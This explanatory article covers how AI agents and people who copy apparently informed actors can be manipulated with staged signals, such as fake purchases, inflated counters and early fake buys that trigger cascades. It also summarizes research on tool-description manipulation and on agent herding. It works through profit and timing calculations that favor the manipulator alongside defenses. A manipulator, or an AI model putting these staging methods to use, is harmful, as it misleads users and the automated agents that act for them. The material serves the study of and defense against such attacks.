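# Manipulating AI agents that copy apparently informed actors

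## What it means to learn from behavior, and to stage it

Social learning means forming beliefs by watching what others do or by talking to them. A diner does this by ordering what most other tables are having when the menu lists sixty unfamiliar dishes. A shopping program does it by picking the kettle with the most buyers, and a trading program does it by buying a share because a trader with a good record has just bought it. The weakness of this method is that anyone who can stage the right behavior can influence the choice.

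Cai, Chen and Fang (2009), in *Observational Learning*, report an experiment with real diners at a Beijing restaurant chain. The menu had about 60 items, according to Duke Today (2009), and in the second of two weeks the researchers put placards on some of the tables. When the placards listed the five most popular dishes, demand for those dishes rose by 13 to 20 percent. Drawing attention to dishes had no significant effect alone, so diners were apparently responding to the dishes' popularity. There was modest evidence of a stronger effect among infrequent customers, and diners who saw the ranking were more satisfied with their meal.

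Copying served these diners well, as it often does. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), explains that people learn from others because others "often possess valuable information". People are more inclined to copy when getting their own information takes effort or money. A regular knows which dishes disappoint. A newcomer could find out by eating through the menu, but looking at what the regular ordered takes less time and money.

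A *follower* is an agent, human or automated, that adjusts its own choice after observing what others did. An *informed actor* is someone whose behavior reflects knowledge the follower lacks. The follower rarely sees that knowledge, so it relies on a *behavioral signal*, a visible trace of someone's choice (a trade, a download, a rating, a citation) that it uses as evidence of what the chooser knows. People also copy for other reasons. *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*, a field study of financial decisions, distinguishes people who treat a peer's purchase as evidence that an asset is good from people who get more out of owning an asset because their peer owns it.

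A *staged signal* is a behavioral signal that someone, the *manipulator*, produces to make followers infer something the manipulator does not believe. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a simple example, an early experiment in which the researchers' accomplices stood and stared up at nothing, and crowds gathered to stare with them. The definition requires both the aim and the disbelief, so an honest expert who buys a bad stock by mistake has not staged a signal, even if the purchase misleads just as many people.

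### Neighboring attacks

Several other ways of misleading an AI agent look similar but call for different defenses. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a comment in a web page's code, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. A staged signal, such as a download count of 40,000, contains no instruction, so a filter that removes hidden commands would not catch it. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* summarizes a Google DeepMind taxonomy that puts hidden instructions in one class and falsified data aimed at networks of agents in another. Staged signals are closer to falsified data, although the data in them can be accurate, as when purchases really happened but don't mean what they appear to mean.

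Data poisoning corrupts the material a system learns from, and so damages the system itself. Staging can leave the system intact and give it misleading evidence when it makes a decision. The two overlap when a system trains on behavior. Search engines and recommenders often treat each click or upvote as evidence that an item is relevant, and *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that agents following scripted patterns corrupt this evidence. When data from what the study calls low-validation agents replaced half of the training data, the model's AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, fell by 8.5 percent. If someone staged clicks to cause such a drop, those clicks would be both staged signals and data poisoning.

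False statements are harder to separate from staged behavior. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) rewrote only the names and descriptions of tools, the external services that an AI agent can call. This raised the average rate at which a DeepSeek model chose the target tool from about 20 percent to more than 81 percent. The result is about advertising copy, since nobody staged any behavior. One of the paper's comparison conditions came closer by adding a fixed boast to each description, including the sentence "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide", and Grok 3 Mini's selection rate went from 19.9 to 89.5 percent. The boast had other sentences too, so how much this one contributed is unknown. The sentence about users is a claim about behavior, whereas 100,000 downloads run up by scripts on the registry's own counter would be a staged signal.

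The distinction matters because an agent can discount a description as the seller's own words, but a counter appears to come from everyone else. Paraphrasing the descriptions, one of the defenses Sneh and colleagues tested, removes persuasive wording but would not change a number. People also treat the two channels differently. *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning* (Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, 2010) found that subjects were more willing to follow a predecessor's advice than to copy the predecessor's action, even when both were equally informative.

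Concealing a true signal leaves followers with too little information, whereas staging a signal misinforms them. For example, a fund that wants a million shares may split its order into hundreds of small ones so that nobody notices a large buyer. Other traders misjudge demand, as the fund intends, but the fund wants each purchase for its own sake, and each reflects what it really thinks of the share.

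### Two hard cases

Suppose an athlete wears a watch in a clearly labeled advertisement. Followers who read the label can see that the athlete may be wearing the watch for money, so they have no reason to infer that the athlete compared watches and picked this one. The athlete also hasn't tried to make anyone think so. A disclosed paid endorsement is therefore not a staged signal, at least toward followers who understand the disclosure.

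AI shopping agents seem able to distinguish paid prominence from apparent merit. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested three models in a mock store with randomly assigned product tags. The models were less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored" and more likely to choose those tagged "Overall Pick". This is only a loose parallel to copying an endorser, because a sponsorship tag marks paid placement rather than an endorser's choice.

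Leaving out the label misleads followers even if the athlete sincerely likes the watch, because they will infer that the choice was unpaid, which the athlete knows is false. American law takes a similar approach. According to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on reviews bars a business from circulating a testimonial from its own officers or employees without the necessary disclosure of the relationship.

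The other case is a well-known investor who buys a stock, lets imitators push up the price, and sells to them. The purchase is real, the investor's own money is at risk, and the public record is correct. Buying the stock is still a staged signal if the investor thinks it is worth no more than its old price, because imitators infer that an expert considers it underpriced.

An investor who really thinks a stock is cheap, and also hopes others will copy the purchase, is not staging anything. Asking whether the investor would have bought with nobody watching helps identify staging, but it isn't quite the definition, since people sometimes buy openly to advertise a belief they actually hold. An honest trade and a staged one can leave identical records, which is a large part of why this form of manipulation is hard to police.

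### What one purchase is worth

*Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) provides a simple model for working out how much a follower should conclude from a single purchase. An item is good or bad with equal probability. Each honest buyer gets a private hint that is right with probability *p*, and the first one buys if the hint is favorable. If *p* = 0.7, an honest first buyer buys the item 70 percent of the time when it is good and 30 percent of the time when it is bad.

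The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim "the item is good" and one honest purchase, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Even odds become 2.33 to 1, which is a 70 percent probability that the item is good.

Now let some of the actors be fakes who always buy. The *fake share*, written ε, is the probability that the actor behind an observation is one of them. A purchase can come from an honest buyer with a favorable hint or from a fake, so:

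P(buy | good) = *p* + (1 − *p*)ε

P(buy | bad) = 1 − *p*(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.3, these are 0.79 and 0.51. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.55, and the probability that the item is good drops to about 61 percent. A follower who doesn't know about the fakes would still put that probability at 70 percent.

Refusals keep their full weight. Fakes never decline, so anyone who declines is honest, and the likelihood ratio of a refusal stays at 0.3/0.7 whatever the fake share. This lopsidedness has a practical consequence. Consider a follower whose own hint, also right 70 percent of the time, is unfavorable. One purchase by a buyer known to be honest would cancel that hint exactly and leave the follower at 50 percent. A purchase from the contaminated pool leaves it at about 40 percent, and the follower walks away. Suspicion of fakes thus costs the sellers of good items some of the persuasive force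 of their honest customers. (Longer runs of purchases can tip followers into an information cascade, in which each one rationally ignores its own evidence, and there the arithmetic gets stranger.)

### Why a manipulator is worse than noise

So far the fakes have behaved much like random error. A simpler follower makes this easiest to see. It does no updating and copies the one action it observes, buying after a purchase and declining after a refusal. When it has only honest actors to copy, it is right 70 percent of the time.

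If fakes buy good and bad items alike, the copier's accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3ε on good items and 0.7(1 − ε) on bad ones. The average is 0.7 − 0.2ε, which never falls below one half. The formula would be the same if the fakes tossed a coin, because fakes who buy everything are also right half the time. Unlike coin-tossers, though, they push only toward buying. Poojary and Berry contrast their fakes on this point with earlier work on recording errors that favor neither action.

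Poojary and Berry's fakes buy the item regardless of its value, but a manipulator could use fakes selectively. Honest buyers already tend to favor good items, so the seller of a bad item has more reason to pay for fakes. Suppose, as an extreme, that fakes appear only on bad items, where they make up a share ε of the actors. Accuracy stays at 0.7 on good items and is still 0.7(1 − ε) on bad ones, so the average is now 0.7 − 0.35ε.

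| Fake share ε | Copier's accuracy, fakes on all items | Copier's accuracy, fakes on bad items only | Likelihood ratio of a purchase, fakes on all items | Likelihood ratio of a purchase, fakes on bad items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.595 | 1.55 | 1.37 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

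When the share of fake buyers exceeds about 0.57, the copier does worse than chance, because bad items attract more purchases than good ones and a purchase becomes evidence against the item. Random purchases can weaken the signal to nothing, but they can't reverse it. A reversal requires fake buyers whose presence depends on whether the item is good. These buyers don't need to know which items are bad, as long as the sellers who hire them mostly sell bad items. If some sellers of good items also hire fake buyers to keep up with rivals, the result falls between the two cases.

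A follower that knew all this could exploit it. With ε = 1 on bad items, it could do the opposite of whatever it saw and be right 65 percent of the time. The worst value for such a follower is ε = 4/7, where a purchase carries no information. If the manipulator raises ε further, purchases become informative again. This is little help in most real settings, because reading the signal backward requires a fair idea of how many fakes there are and where they gather.

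### What an attack needs

Staging succeeds when four conditions hold: the follower bases its choice on the behavior, it cannot tell staged behavior from real, its response is predictable, and the manipulator gains more from that response than it gives up to stage the behavior. An allegation from publishing illustrates all four. According to Publishing Trends' *How Business Books Can Be Dirty Business* (2000), Business Week alleged in 1995 that two management consultants had spent at least $250,000 on a ring of buyers, who bought 10,000 or more copies of the consultants' own book at key retailers. Bulk purchases of another 30,000 to 40,000 copies allegedly went through a network of bookstores. The book made the bestseller lists.

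The scheme depended on people treating a place on such a list as evidence of merit. AI agents respond to popularity too. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that visible recommendation counts moved all 13 models they tested away from their independent judgments. The size of this effect probably depends on how much the agent already knows. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites evidence that agents revise their choices when their own confidence is low and their peers appear highly confident, which is consistent with the result for the Beijing diners who came less often.

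The alleged buyers spread their orders across many shops so that no single retailer would grow suspicious. This concealment protected the scheme at its weakest point. The New York Times later began printing a dagger beside business books with bulk orders, which gives readers the missing explanation for the sales. Automated followers seldom get such a notice. *Behind the Prompt* concludes that the proportion of agents in a population acting autonomously, rather than on someone's direction, cannot be estimated from behavior alone. Without such an estimate, a follower has no ε for the formula and cannot discount a purchase by the right amount.

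Predictability seems to be what most exposes AI agents to manipulation, though the evidence is mixed. All three models that Allouah and colleagues studied favored products with higher ratings and more reviews, so a manipulator would know to inflate both. But the strength of the response varied sharply between models, and an update to one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, shifted market share between products and flipped its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. A manipulator who had tuned a campaign to the old version might have had to start again. Still, one model can shop for a great many customers, and whatever a manipulator learns by testing it should apply to most of them until the next update.

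The consultants had little need to profit from the book itself. Publishing Trends puts the going rate for a bestselling author's speech at $30,000, so nine speeches would have covered the $250,000, not counting any consulting work that the title brought in.

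## How a few fake actions can start a cascade

When private hints are right 70 percent of the time, one honest purchase raises a follower's confidence that an item is good from 50 to 70 percent. A second purchase immediately afterward can make every later buyer's own hint irrelevant to their choice. Two papers from 1992 showed how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) has people choose in turn from a continuous range of options, only one of which earns a return. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) limits the choice to adopting or rejecting, and the later models of fake buyers build on this version.

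### Two purchases that settle the matter

Buyers arrive one at a time, each with a private hint of accuracy *p* about whether an item is good. Each buyer sees all its predecessors' actions but not their hints. It combines those actions with its own hint by Bayes' rule and buys if the item is more likely good than bad. When the evidence balances exactly, it follows its own hint.

Let *p* = 0.7, and suppose the item is bad. The first buyer can rely only on its own hint, which is favorable 30 percent of the time. Suppose it gets a favorable hint and buys. The second buyer can infer that the first had a favorable hint. If the second buyer's own hint is unfavorable, the two hints cancel out and it refuses. If its hint is also favorable, it is about 84 percent sure that the item is good, and it buys. So far, each buyer's action has revealed its hint.

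If the second buyer also buys and the third has an unfavorable hint, that hint cancels one of the two favorable ones. This leaves a 70 percent chance that the item is good, so the third buyer buys. It would also have bought with a favorable hint, so the fourth buyer learns nothing from its purchase. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and buys whatever its own hint is, as does every later buyer, so two wrong hints can lead to ten thousand purchases.

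Buyers only need to track the difference between the numbers of purchases and refusals. A buy cascade starts when purchases lead by two, and a refusal cascade starts when refusals lead by two. For a bad item, the chance that the buy cascade comes first is (1 − *p*)² / ((1 − *p*)² + *p*²), or 15.5 percent. In the original 1992 version, a buyer whose evidence is balanced tosses a coin, so the second purchase may come from a coin toss rather than a good hint, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 25 percent. If buyers could see each other's hints, they would eventually settle on the right choice almost surely.

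Cascades also start quickly. Each successive pair of buyers has a 42 percent chance of making opposite choices, in which case no cascade starts, so the chance that none has begun after ten buyers is only about 1.3 percent. Refusals can cascade too. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites evidence that patients refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

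### A walk between two walls

Poojary and Berry add their fakes to this queue and assume that the honest buyers know the fake share ε but not who is fake. A refusal still counts for one full hint, but a purchase counts for only a fraction of one, which they write η:

η = log [P(buy | good) / P(buy | bad)] / log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

For *p* = 0.7, the weight η is 1 with no fakes, 0.80 when the fake share is 10 percent and 0.52 when it is 30 percent. The buyers' running score is *h* = η × (purchases) − (refusals). A buyer's own hint is worth exactly 1, so once the score rises above +1 or falls below −1, the hint can't outweigh it and a cascade begins.

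How many purchases in a row are needed to pass the right-hand wall depends on η. With α = *p*/(1 − *p*), the fake share at which *r* purchases from a standing start stop being enough is:

ε_r = (α − α^(1/r)) / (α^(1/r + 1) − 1)

For *p* = 0.7, two purchases are enough to start a cascade until the fake share reaches about 0.314. It takes three purchases from there to about 0.481, and four from there to about 0.583.

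These steps produce Poojary and Berry's strangest result, which is that adding fakes can make the cascade they are pushing for less likely. Take a bad item at the first of those thresholds. The probability of seeing a purchase there, counting fakes and misled honest buyers, is *f* = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.314, or about 0.52. Their formulas for the chance of a buy cascade are:

just below the threshold: *f*² / (1 − 2(1 − *f*)*f*²) ≈ 0.365

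just above it: *f*³ (1 + (1 − *f*)*f*²) / (1 − 2(1 − *f*)*f*²) ≈ 0.215

One more fake in a thousand arrivals barely changes how often purchases appear, but it stops two purchases in a row from convincing a buyer with an unfavorable hint. This cuts the manipulator's chance of success by about 41 percent.

Something similar happens when the share of fakes is close to zero. A purchase and a refusal cancel if there are no fakes, but even a few fakes make the refusal weigh slightly more, so agents who see a mixed record lean toward refusing. The chance of a buy cascade on a bad item falls from 15.5 to 13.8 percent as soon as fakes become possible, and by the paper's formulas, the fake share has to exceed roughly 2 percent before the manipulator is better off than with none. For a good item, the chance falls by more, from 84 to 75 percent, although hardly any of the buyers are fake.

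When followers know the fake share and their hints are right 70 percent of the time, the chance of a buy cascade on a bad item peaks at 36.5 percent, just under the first threshold. It settles at about 34 percent as the fake share approaches 1. With weaker hints, followers are less protected, and the corresponding limit rises to about 58 percent as *p* falls toward one half.

### Fakes pushing both ways

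Rivals can hire fakes too. *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents* (Han, 2024) adds a share β of fakes who always refuse. A refusal may then be fake, so it also gets a reduced weight. If 30 percent of arrivals always buy and 10 percent always refuse, Han's formulas give a purchase a weight of 0.48 and a refusal a weight of 0.73. All the thresholds are multiplied by (1 − β), so the first falls from 0.314 to 0.283, and three purchases are now needed instead of two.

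In Han's simulations of a bad item, raising β leads to fewer buy cascades and smaller sudden drops for most values of the fake share. Han describes the second group, the refusers, as compensating for the first. That is fair for a bad item, but on a good item the refusers push followers toward the wrong answer. Because of them, followers can also no longer treat a refusal as proof that the agent who made it was honest.

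### Followers who assume there are no fakes

Everything so far depends on followers knowing ε. If followers instead assume it is zero, they give each purchase full weight and join in as soon as purchases lead by two, but purchases are more common than they think. The chance of a buy cascade on a bad item becomes *f*² / (*f*² + (1 − *f*)²), with *f* = 0.3 + 0.7ε as before.

| Fake share ε | Purchases in a row that start a cascade, if followers know ε | Chance of a buy cascade on a bad item, if followers know ε | Same chance, if followers assume no fakes |
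|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 22% | 26% |
| just under 0.314 | 2 | 36.5% | 54% |
| just over 0.314 | 3 | 21.5% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 27% | 78% |
| close to 1 | no limit | 34% | close to 100% |

For these followers there are no thresholds, and every extra fake helps the manipulator. About 30 percent fakes is enough to make the wrong cascade more likely than not. Followers can seldom estimate ε, so the last column is probably closer to practice than the one before it.

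Assuming too many fakes also hurts followers. If every buyer is honest but followers believe that 35 percent are fake, they are right less often overall than if they had trusted everyone. A bad item sets off a buy cascade only about 3 percent of the time, but a good item does so only 56 percent of the time, down from 84.

How much a small error matters is less clear. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) contrasts a result by Bohren and Hauser, in which learning survives minor mistakes about how others behave, with one by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, in which even a slight mistake about other people's preferences or types can make learning fail. A follower that misjudges the share of fakes is mistaken about types, so the second result seems more relevant. In the model of *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023), everyone misjudges the quality of other people's information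 in the same way. According to the summary in *Learning about informativeness*, slightly underrating others can improve learning so much that the expected number of agents who choose wrongly is finite. A follower may therefore learn better if it discounts purchases a little more than its best guess warrants, though that model contains no fakes.

The opposite mistake is to treat each purchase as fresh evidence when most buyers were copying. People who make this mistake become more confident with each copied purchase. In the 1992 model this doesn't happen, because everyone knows that the later purchases are uninformative. Bohren (2016) finds that wrong beliefs become entrenched when people greatly overestimate how much new information others' actions contain.

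### Fakes that arrive first

Poojary and Berry assume that fake actions occur at random, which understates the risk to followers. A manipulator who can choose when to act will act early, because the first few actions almost entirely determine the outcome.

When an item is bad and followers suspect nothing, a fake first purchase raises the chance of a buy cascade from 15.5 to 41 percent, even if everyone afterwards is honest. If the first two purchases are fake, a cascade is certain. Those two purchases are more effective than a 31 percent share of fakes spread evenly over the whole market, because most of those fakes arrive after the outcome has been decided. Knowing the average fake share hardly helps followers. One who correctly believes that 20 percent of buyers are fake, but thinks they arrive at random, still joins in after two purchases. To account for the timing, a follower would need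 a separate fake share ε for each position in the queue, with the highest values at the front.

A single fake purchase may be enough to start a cascade in two situations. The first is when the first buyer has a reputation for being well informed. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person's information is known to be even slightly better than everyone else's, all later people follow that person. A manipulator who can pass for such an expert therefore needs only one purchase. The second is when private evidence takes money or effort to obtain. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues points out that the second buyer then has no reason to obtain any, since it could at most offset the evidence from the first purchase. Later buyers don't obtain any either, so everyone copies the first buyer. A shopping program that could test a product but skips the test to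 save time is in much the same position.

### Followers who see only a total

In the model, followers also see the full sequence of actions. Without fakes, they need only the lead of purchases over refusals, but with fakes the order can matter. Once a refusal cascade has begun, honest buyers refuse whatever their hints, so any later purchase must be fake. A follower who sees the sequence can ignore those purchases, but one who sees only the totals can't tell when they came, and a late burst of them could change its mind.

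Many public counters leave out refusals. A car's sales figure, for example, doesn't include people who looked at the car and decided not to buy it. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model in which buyers see only the number of earlier purchases and don't know their own place in the queue. Only buy cascades can occur in this model, and in a large population one occurs whether the item is good or bad, even without manipulation. If buyers know roughly how late they are, they can read a low count as a sign that many others declined, and refusal cascades become possible again. This suggests that a count is easier to interpret when shown with the number of people who considered the item, or at least how long it has been on sale.

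Missing information about timing doesn't always hurt agents in the expected way. In *Informative Imitation* (2026), agents see how many of their recent predecessors took an action but not how long the herd has lasted. Herds become more informative when uninformed agents are more likely to join them, and for some parameter values the same market can settle into more than one steady state. In such a market, it would be hard to predict from the rules alone how far the effects of a few staged actions would spread.

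### Evidence strong enough to resist a crowd

In the examples above, no buyer's hint can justify more than 70 percent confidence. Private signals with such a limit on their strength are called *bounded*. They are *unbounded* if arbitrarily strong ones sometimes occur, however rarely. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that wrong herds can arise if and only if the signals are bounded. When signals are unbounded, somebody eventually gets evidence strong enough to refuse to buy, however long the run of purchases, and everyone else learns a great deal from that refusal.

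No amount of data could distinguish a market where very strong signals are extremely rare (unbounded signals) from one where they never occur (bounded signals). The survey gives an example of each, with signals spread between 0 and 1. In the bounded example, the densities are 3/2 − *s* for a bad item and 1/2 + *s* for a good one, so the strongest favorable signal is three times as likely when the item is good, and confidence stops at 75 percent. In the unbounded example, the densities are 2 − 2*s* and 2*s*, and confidence can come arbitrarily close to certainty. Learning from unbounded signals can still be so slow that it looks like no learning, and any fixed cost of obtaining them, however small, brings wrong cascades back.

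The guarantee also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. In the published version of their paper, Smith and Sørensen (2000) found that when preferences differ, beliefs may stall at a point where no one can learn anything decisive from past actions, and even people with the same preferences keep splitting between two choices forever. Programs that shop for customers with different tastes might get stuck in the same way even if no one manipulates them.

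Modest improvements in private evidence can't replace very strong evidence, and they can make a correct cascade less likely. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025) examines how a planner should spend a limited budget on making hints more accurate. When hints are right 70 percent of the time for both good and bad items, the chance of a correct cascade is 0.84. If the planner makes hints very slightly more accurate for only one kind of item, that chance falls to about 0.75, because a single action on one side then outweighs any opposing hint and a cascade can start at once. A planner with a small budget may do best to leave some of it unspent.

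### Why cascades break easily

A cascade involving millions of people may contain no more evidence than its first two actions. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal less informative than one person's private hint can break it. This result assumes that people toss a coin when the evidence is tied. If they follow their own hints instead, the public signal has to be as strong as one hint. Human experiments fit this to some extent. Hashemi and colleagues note that reanalyses of some popularity studies found that mistaken cascades tended to correct themselves.

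Followers who know that some purchases are fake need even less evidence to stop copying. With a fake share of 30 percent, two purchases bring the score to 1.03, just past the threshold for copying. A public test result only 3 percent more likely for a bad item than for a good one would bring the score back, and the next buyer would act on its own hint.

Unsuspecting followers put the score at 2, so the defender has to publish something worth a full hint. Even then, if 31 percent of arrivals are fake, purchases keep coming and the wrong cascade forms again about 78 percent of the time. Publishing repeatedly helps. In the 1992 paper's example, where hints are right 75 percent of the time and there are no fakes, the chance of being in the correct cascade after a thousand people is 81 percent. It rises to 86 percent with an average of one public signal along the way, and to 98 percent with an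 average of ten. These signals have to be honest. A correct cascade is just as fragile as a wrong one, so a manipulator who can plant one believable bad report can break it.

The same paper proves that public information helps everyone once a cascade has begun, but that a noisy announcement before the first decision can leave some people worse off because the early actions then reveal less.

A defender can also make some followers more independent. *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks* (2026) mentions proposals to hide early agents from one another, so that each acts on its own evidence. In *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017), Peres, Rácz and colleagues instead have occasional agents throughout the sequence ignore the crowd. This works best when the agent at position *t* does so with probability *c*/*t*. If hints are right 70 percent of the time, *c* is about 24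 by their formula, so roughly the first two dozen agents decide alone, and by the thousandth only about one in forty does. The chance of error then falls toward zero as about 7/*t*, which would be 0.7 percent at the thousandth agent if the long-run formula is already accurate by then.

Their model has no fakes, but fakes who only buy should find it hard to mask these independent agents. In a wrong buy cascade, only the independents refuse, and staged purchases can't erase those refusals, however many there are. Fakes who also refuse, like Han's, could make the refusals harder to interpret.

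## When staging a signal pays

Two fake purchases can be enough to start a cascade, but a manipulator has reason to make them only if the cascade is worth more than they cost. The expected profit is:

profit = *R* × *S* − *C* − *qF*

*R* is the followers' response, such as the number of cents by which they move a price. *S* is the stake, or what the manipulator gains from each unit of that response. *C* is the cost of staging the signal, and *qF* is the expected penalty, which is the chance *q* of a fine multiplied by its size *F*. The stake can be in a different market from the signal. For example, the consultants who allegedly bought up their own book stood to gain mostly from speaking fees.

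### One attack with two stakes

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents implies a 50 percent chance. Some of these markets sell shares by formula. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes one such formula, the constant product rule. A pool holds *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares, and a "yes" share costs *n*/(*n* + *y*) dollars. When someone buys "yes" shares, each dollar they spend adds one share of each kind to the pool. They then receive "yes" shares from the pool until the product *yn* returns to its old value.

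Suppose the pool starts with 1,000 shares of each kind, and the event's true chance is 50 percent. A manipulator who spends $105.54 gets about 201 yes shares and pushes the price to 55 cents. Those shares are worth $100.50 on average, so the push costs about $5. Suppose also that programs on a second exchange respond by raising the price there by 3 cents, and that the manipulator faces a 1 percent chance of a $5,000 fine, which adds $50 to the expected cost.

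A manipulator with 100 shares to sell on the second exchange gains $3 there from the staged purchase but loses $52 overall. With 10,000 shares, the same purchase brings in $300, or $245 after costs. The attack breaks even at about 1,835 shares.

The fine is the main deterrent for small players, because without some fixed cost, a little manipulation would be profitable with almost any side bet. Halving the push to 2.5 cents cuts its cost by three quarters, to $1.25, but cuts the gain only by half if the copying programs respond in proportion. Without the fine, even the holder of 100 shares would then make 25 cents on the smaller push.

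### Why a purchase raises the price

All this assumes that others respond to a trade, which they do because the trader may know something. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a dealer who quotes one price for selling a share and a lower one for buying it. Some customers have private information, while others trade because they need cash or want to invest. The dealer can't tell them apart and loses money to the informed ones, so competition leads it to set each price at the share's expected value given that a customer wants to trade at that price.

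For example, the follower could be a dealer trading a share that is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110. If 20 percent of customers know which, and the rest buy or sell at random, a customer has a 60 percent chance of buying when the share is worth $110 and a 40 percent chance when it is worth $90, so a purchase has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The dealer therefore charges $102 and pays $98. After one purchase, it charges $103.85 and pays $100.

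The moving price also prevents the cascades that fake buyers can start when the price is fixed. If every customer ignored private information, trades would reveal nothing and the dealer would buy and sell at a single price. Anyone with private information could then profit by trading on it. Downloads of a free program lack this safeguard because the price stays at zero however many people download it.

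Glosten and Milgrom assume that the dealer knows the statistical pattern of arriving customers, which is much like assuming that followers know the fake share. If there are too many insiders, the dealer may have to set its buying and selling prices so far apart that nobody trades.

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, lets traders choose how much to buy. A single insider knows the value of the asset, "noise traders" buy and sell at random, and market makers see only everyone's net orders. In equilibrium, the price moves in proportion to those orders:

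price = starting price + λ × (net orders), where λ = ½ × σ_v / σ_u

Here σ_v is the standard deviation of the asset's value, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. If σ_v is $10 and σ_u is 1,000 shares, a net purchase of 1,000 shares raises the price by $5, and the insider expects to make $5,000 at the noise traders' expense. If σ_u doubles, the same purchase raises the price by only $2.50, so the insider trades twice as much and expects to make $10,000.

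### Passing for an informed trader

If the market responds to traders who may be informed, an uninformed trader can try to pass for an informed one. Allen and Gale (1992) showed that an uninformed speculator can profit just by buying shares and selling them again, even when everyone else is rational. Other investors only need to think the speculator might be informed.

A much simpler example shows why rational followers might keep copying investors who are sometimes uninformed. Suppose well-known investors sometimes buy a $100 share quietly and then disclose the purchase. In 60 percent of cases they know it is worth $110, and in the rest they know nothing and it is worth $100. News of a purchase should lift the price to $106. Followers who buy at that price gain $4 when the investor was informed and lose $6 when the investor was not, so they break even on average and have no reason to stop.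 An investor who knew nothing can then sell at a $6 profit, as long as followers don't notice the sale until it is over.

### Why a round trip should gain nothing

Selling pushes the price back down, so a trader who buys shares and then sells them can lose money. Suppose each share bought raises the price by $2, each share sold lowers it by $2, and the trader deals at the new price each time. Starting from $100, three shares cost $102 + $104 + $106 = $312. Selling them brings in $104 + $102 + $100 = $306, a loss of $6.

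A *round trip* is a series of trades that leaves the trader's holding where it began. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) proves that if a trade's lasting effect on the price does not change over time, that effect must be proportional to the size of the trade. Otherwise, some series of round trips has expected profits that grow without limit, even relative to their risk. A trade's temporary effect on the price need not be proportional to its size.

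Suppose a trade moves the price by the square root of its size, in cents, rather than in proportion to its size. Buying 100 shares one at a time raises the price by $1, and the shares cost an average of 50.5 cents more than the starting price. Selling all 100 in one block lowers the price by only 10 cents, so they sell for 90 cents above the starting price and the trader makes $39.50. Huberman and Stanzl note that several empirical studies had estimated disproportionate effects of this general kind. They argue that either those markets allowed manipulation, or the studies wrongly assumed that effects were stable over time or that temporary and lasting effects were the same.

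The argument that round trips gain nothing has four premises, and each can fail.

A trader can profit by buying shares and then selling them if purchases raise the price more than sales lower it. Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, give a reason why this might happen. Uninformed buyers can usually choose when to trade, so they cluster at times when they are less likely to meet an insider. At other times, a purchase moves the price further than a sale because it is more likely to come from an informed trader. Suppose the price starts at $100, each purchase adds $3, each sale subtracts $1, and every trade happens at the new price. Three shares then cost $318 and sell for $321.

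The market's sensitivity to orders must also stay the same between the purchase and the sale. A trader has an advantage if they can buy when orders move the price a lot and sell when orders move it less.

Other people's orders must also not depend on the manipulator's. Huberman and Stanzl treat those orders as random, averaging zero, but this premise fails when there are followers. In the market where every share moves the price by $2, suppose copying programs buy three shares as soon as the manipulator has bought three. The manipulator then sells at $110, $108 and $106, making a $12 profit instead of a $6 loss.

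Finally, all the profit must come from the round trip. A manipulator with a large enough side bet can lose money on the visible trades and still profit overall.

Another reason Huberman and Stanzl's result doesn't rule out Allen and Gale's is that Allen and Gale limit how much anyone can trade. Their speculator makes a profit but can't scale it up to the point where the market breaks down.

*Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025) studies what happens when many funds follow one published rule. Its main example is the volatility-targeting fund, which holds less of a risky asset when its recent price swings have been large. A trader who causes a brief swing can predict how much these funds will sell and when they will buy again. The funds react to other people's trades as mechanically as a copying program would, although they aren't trying to learn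 what anyone knows.

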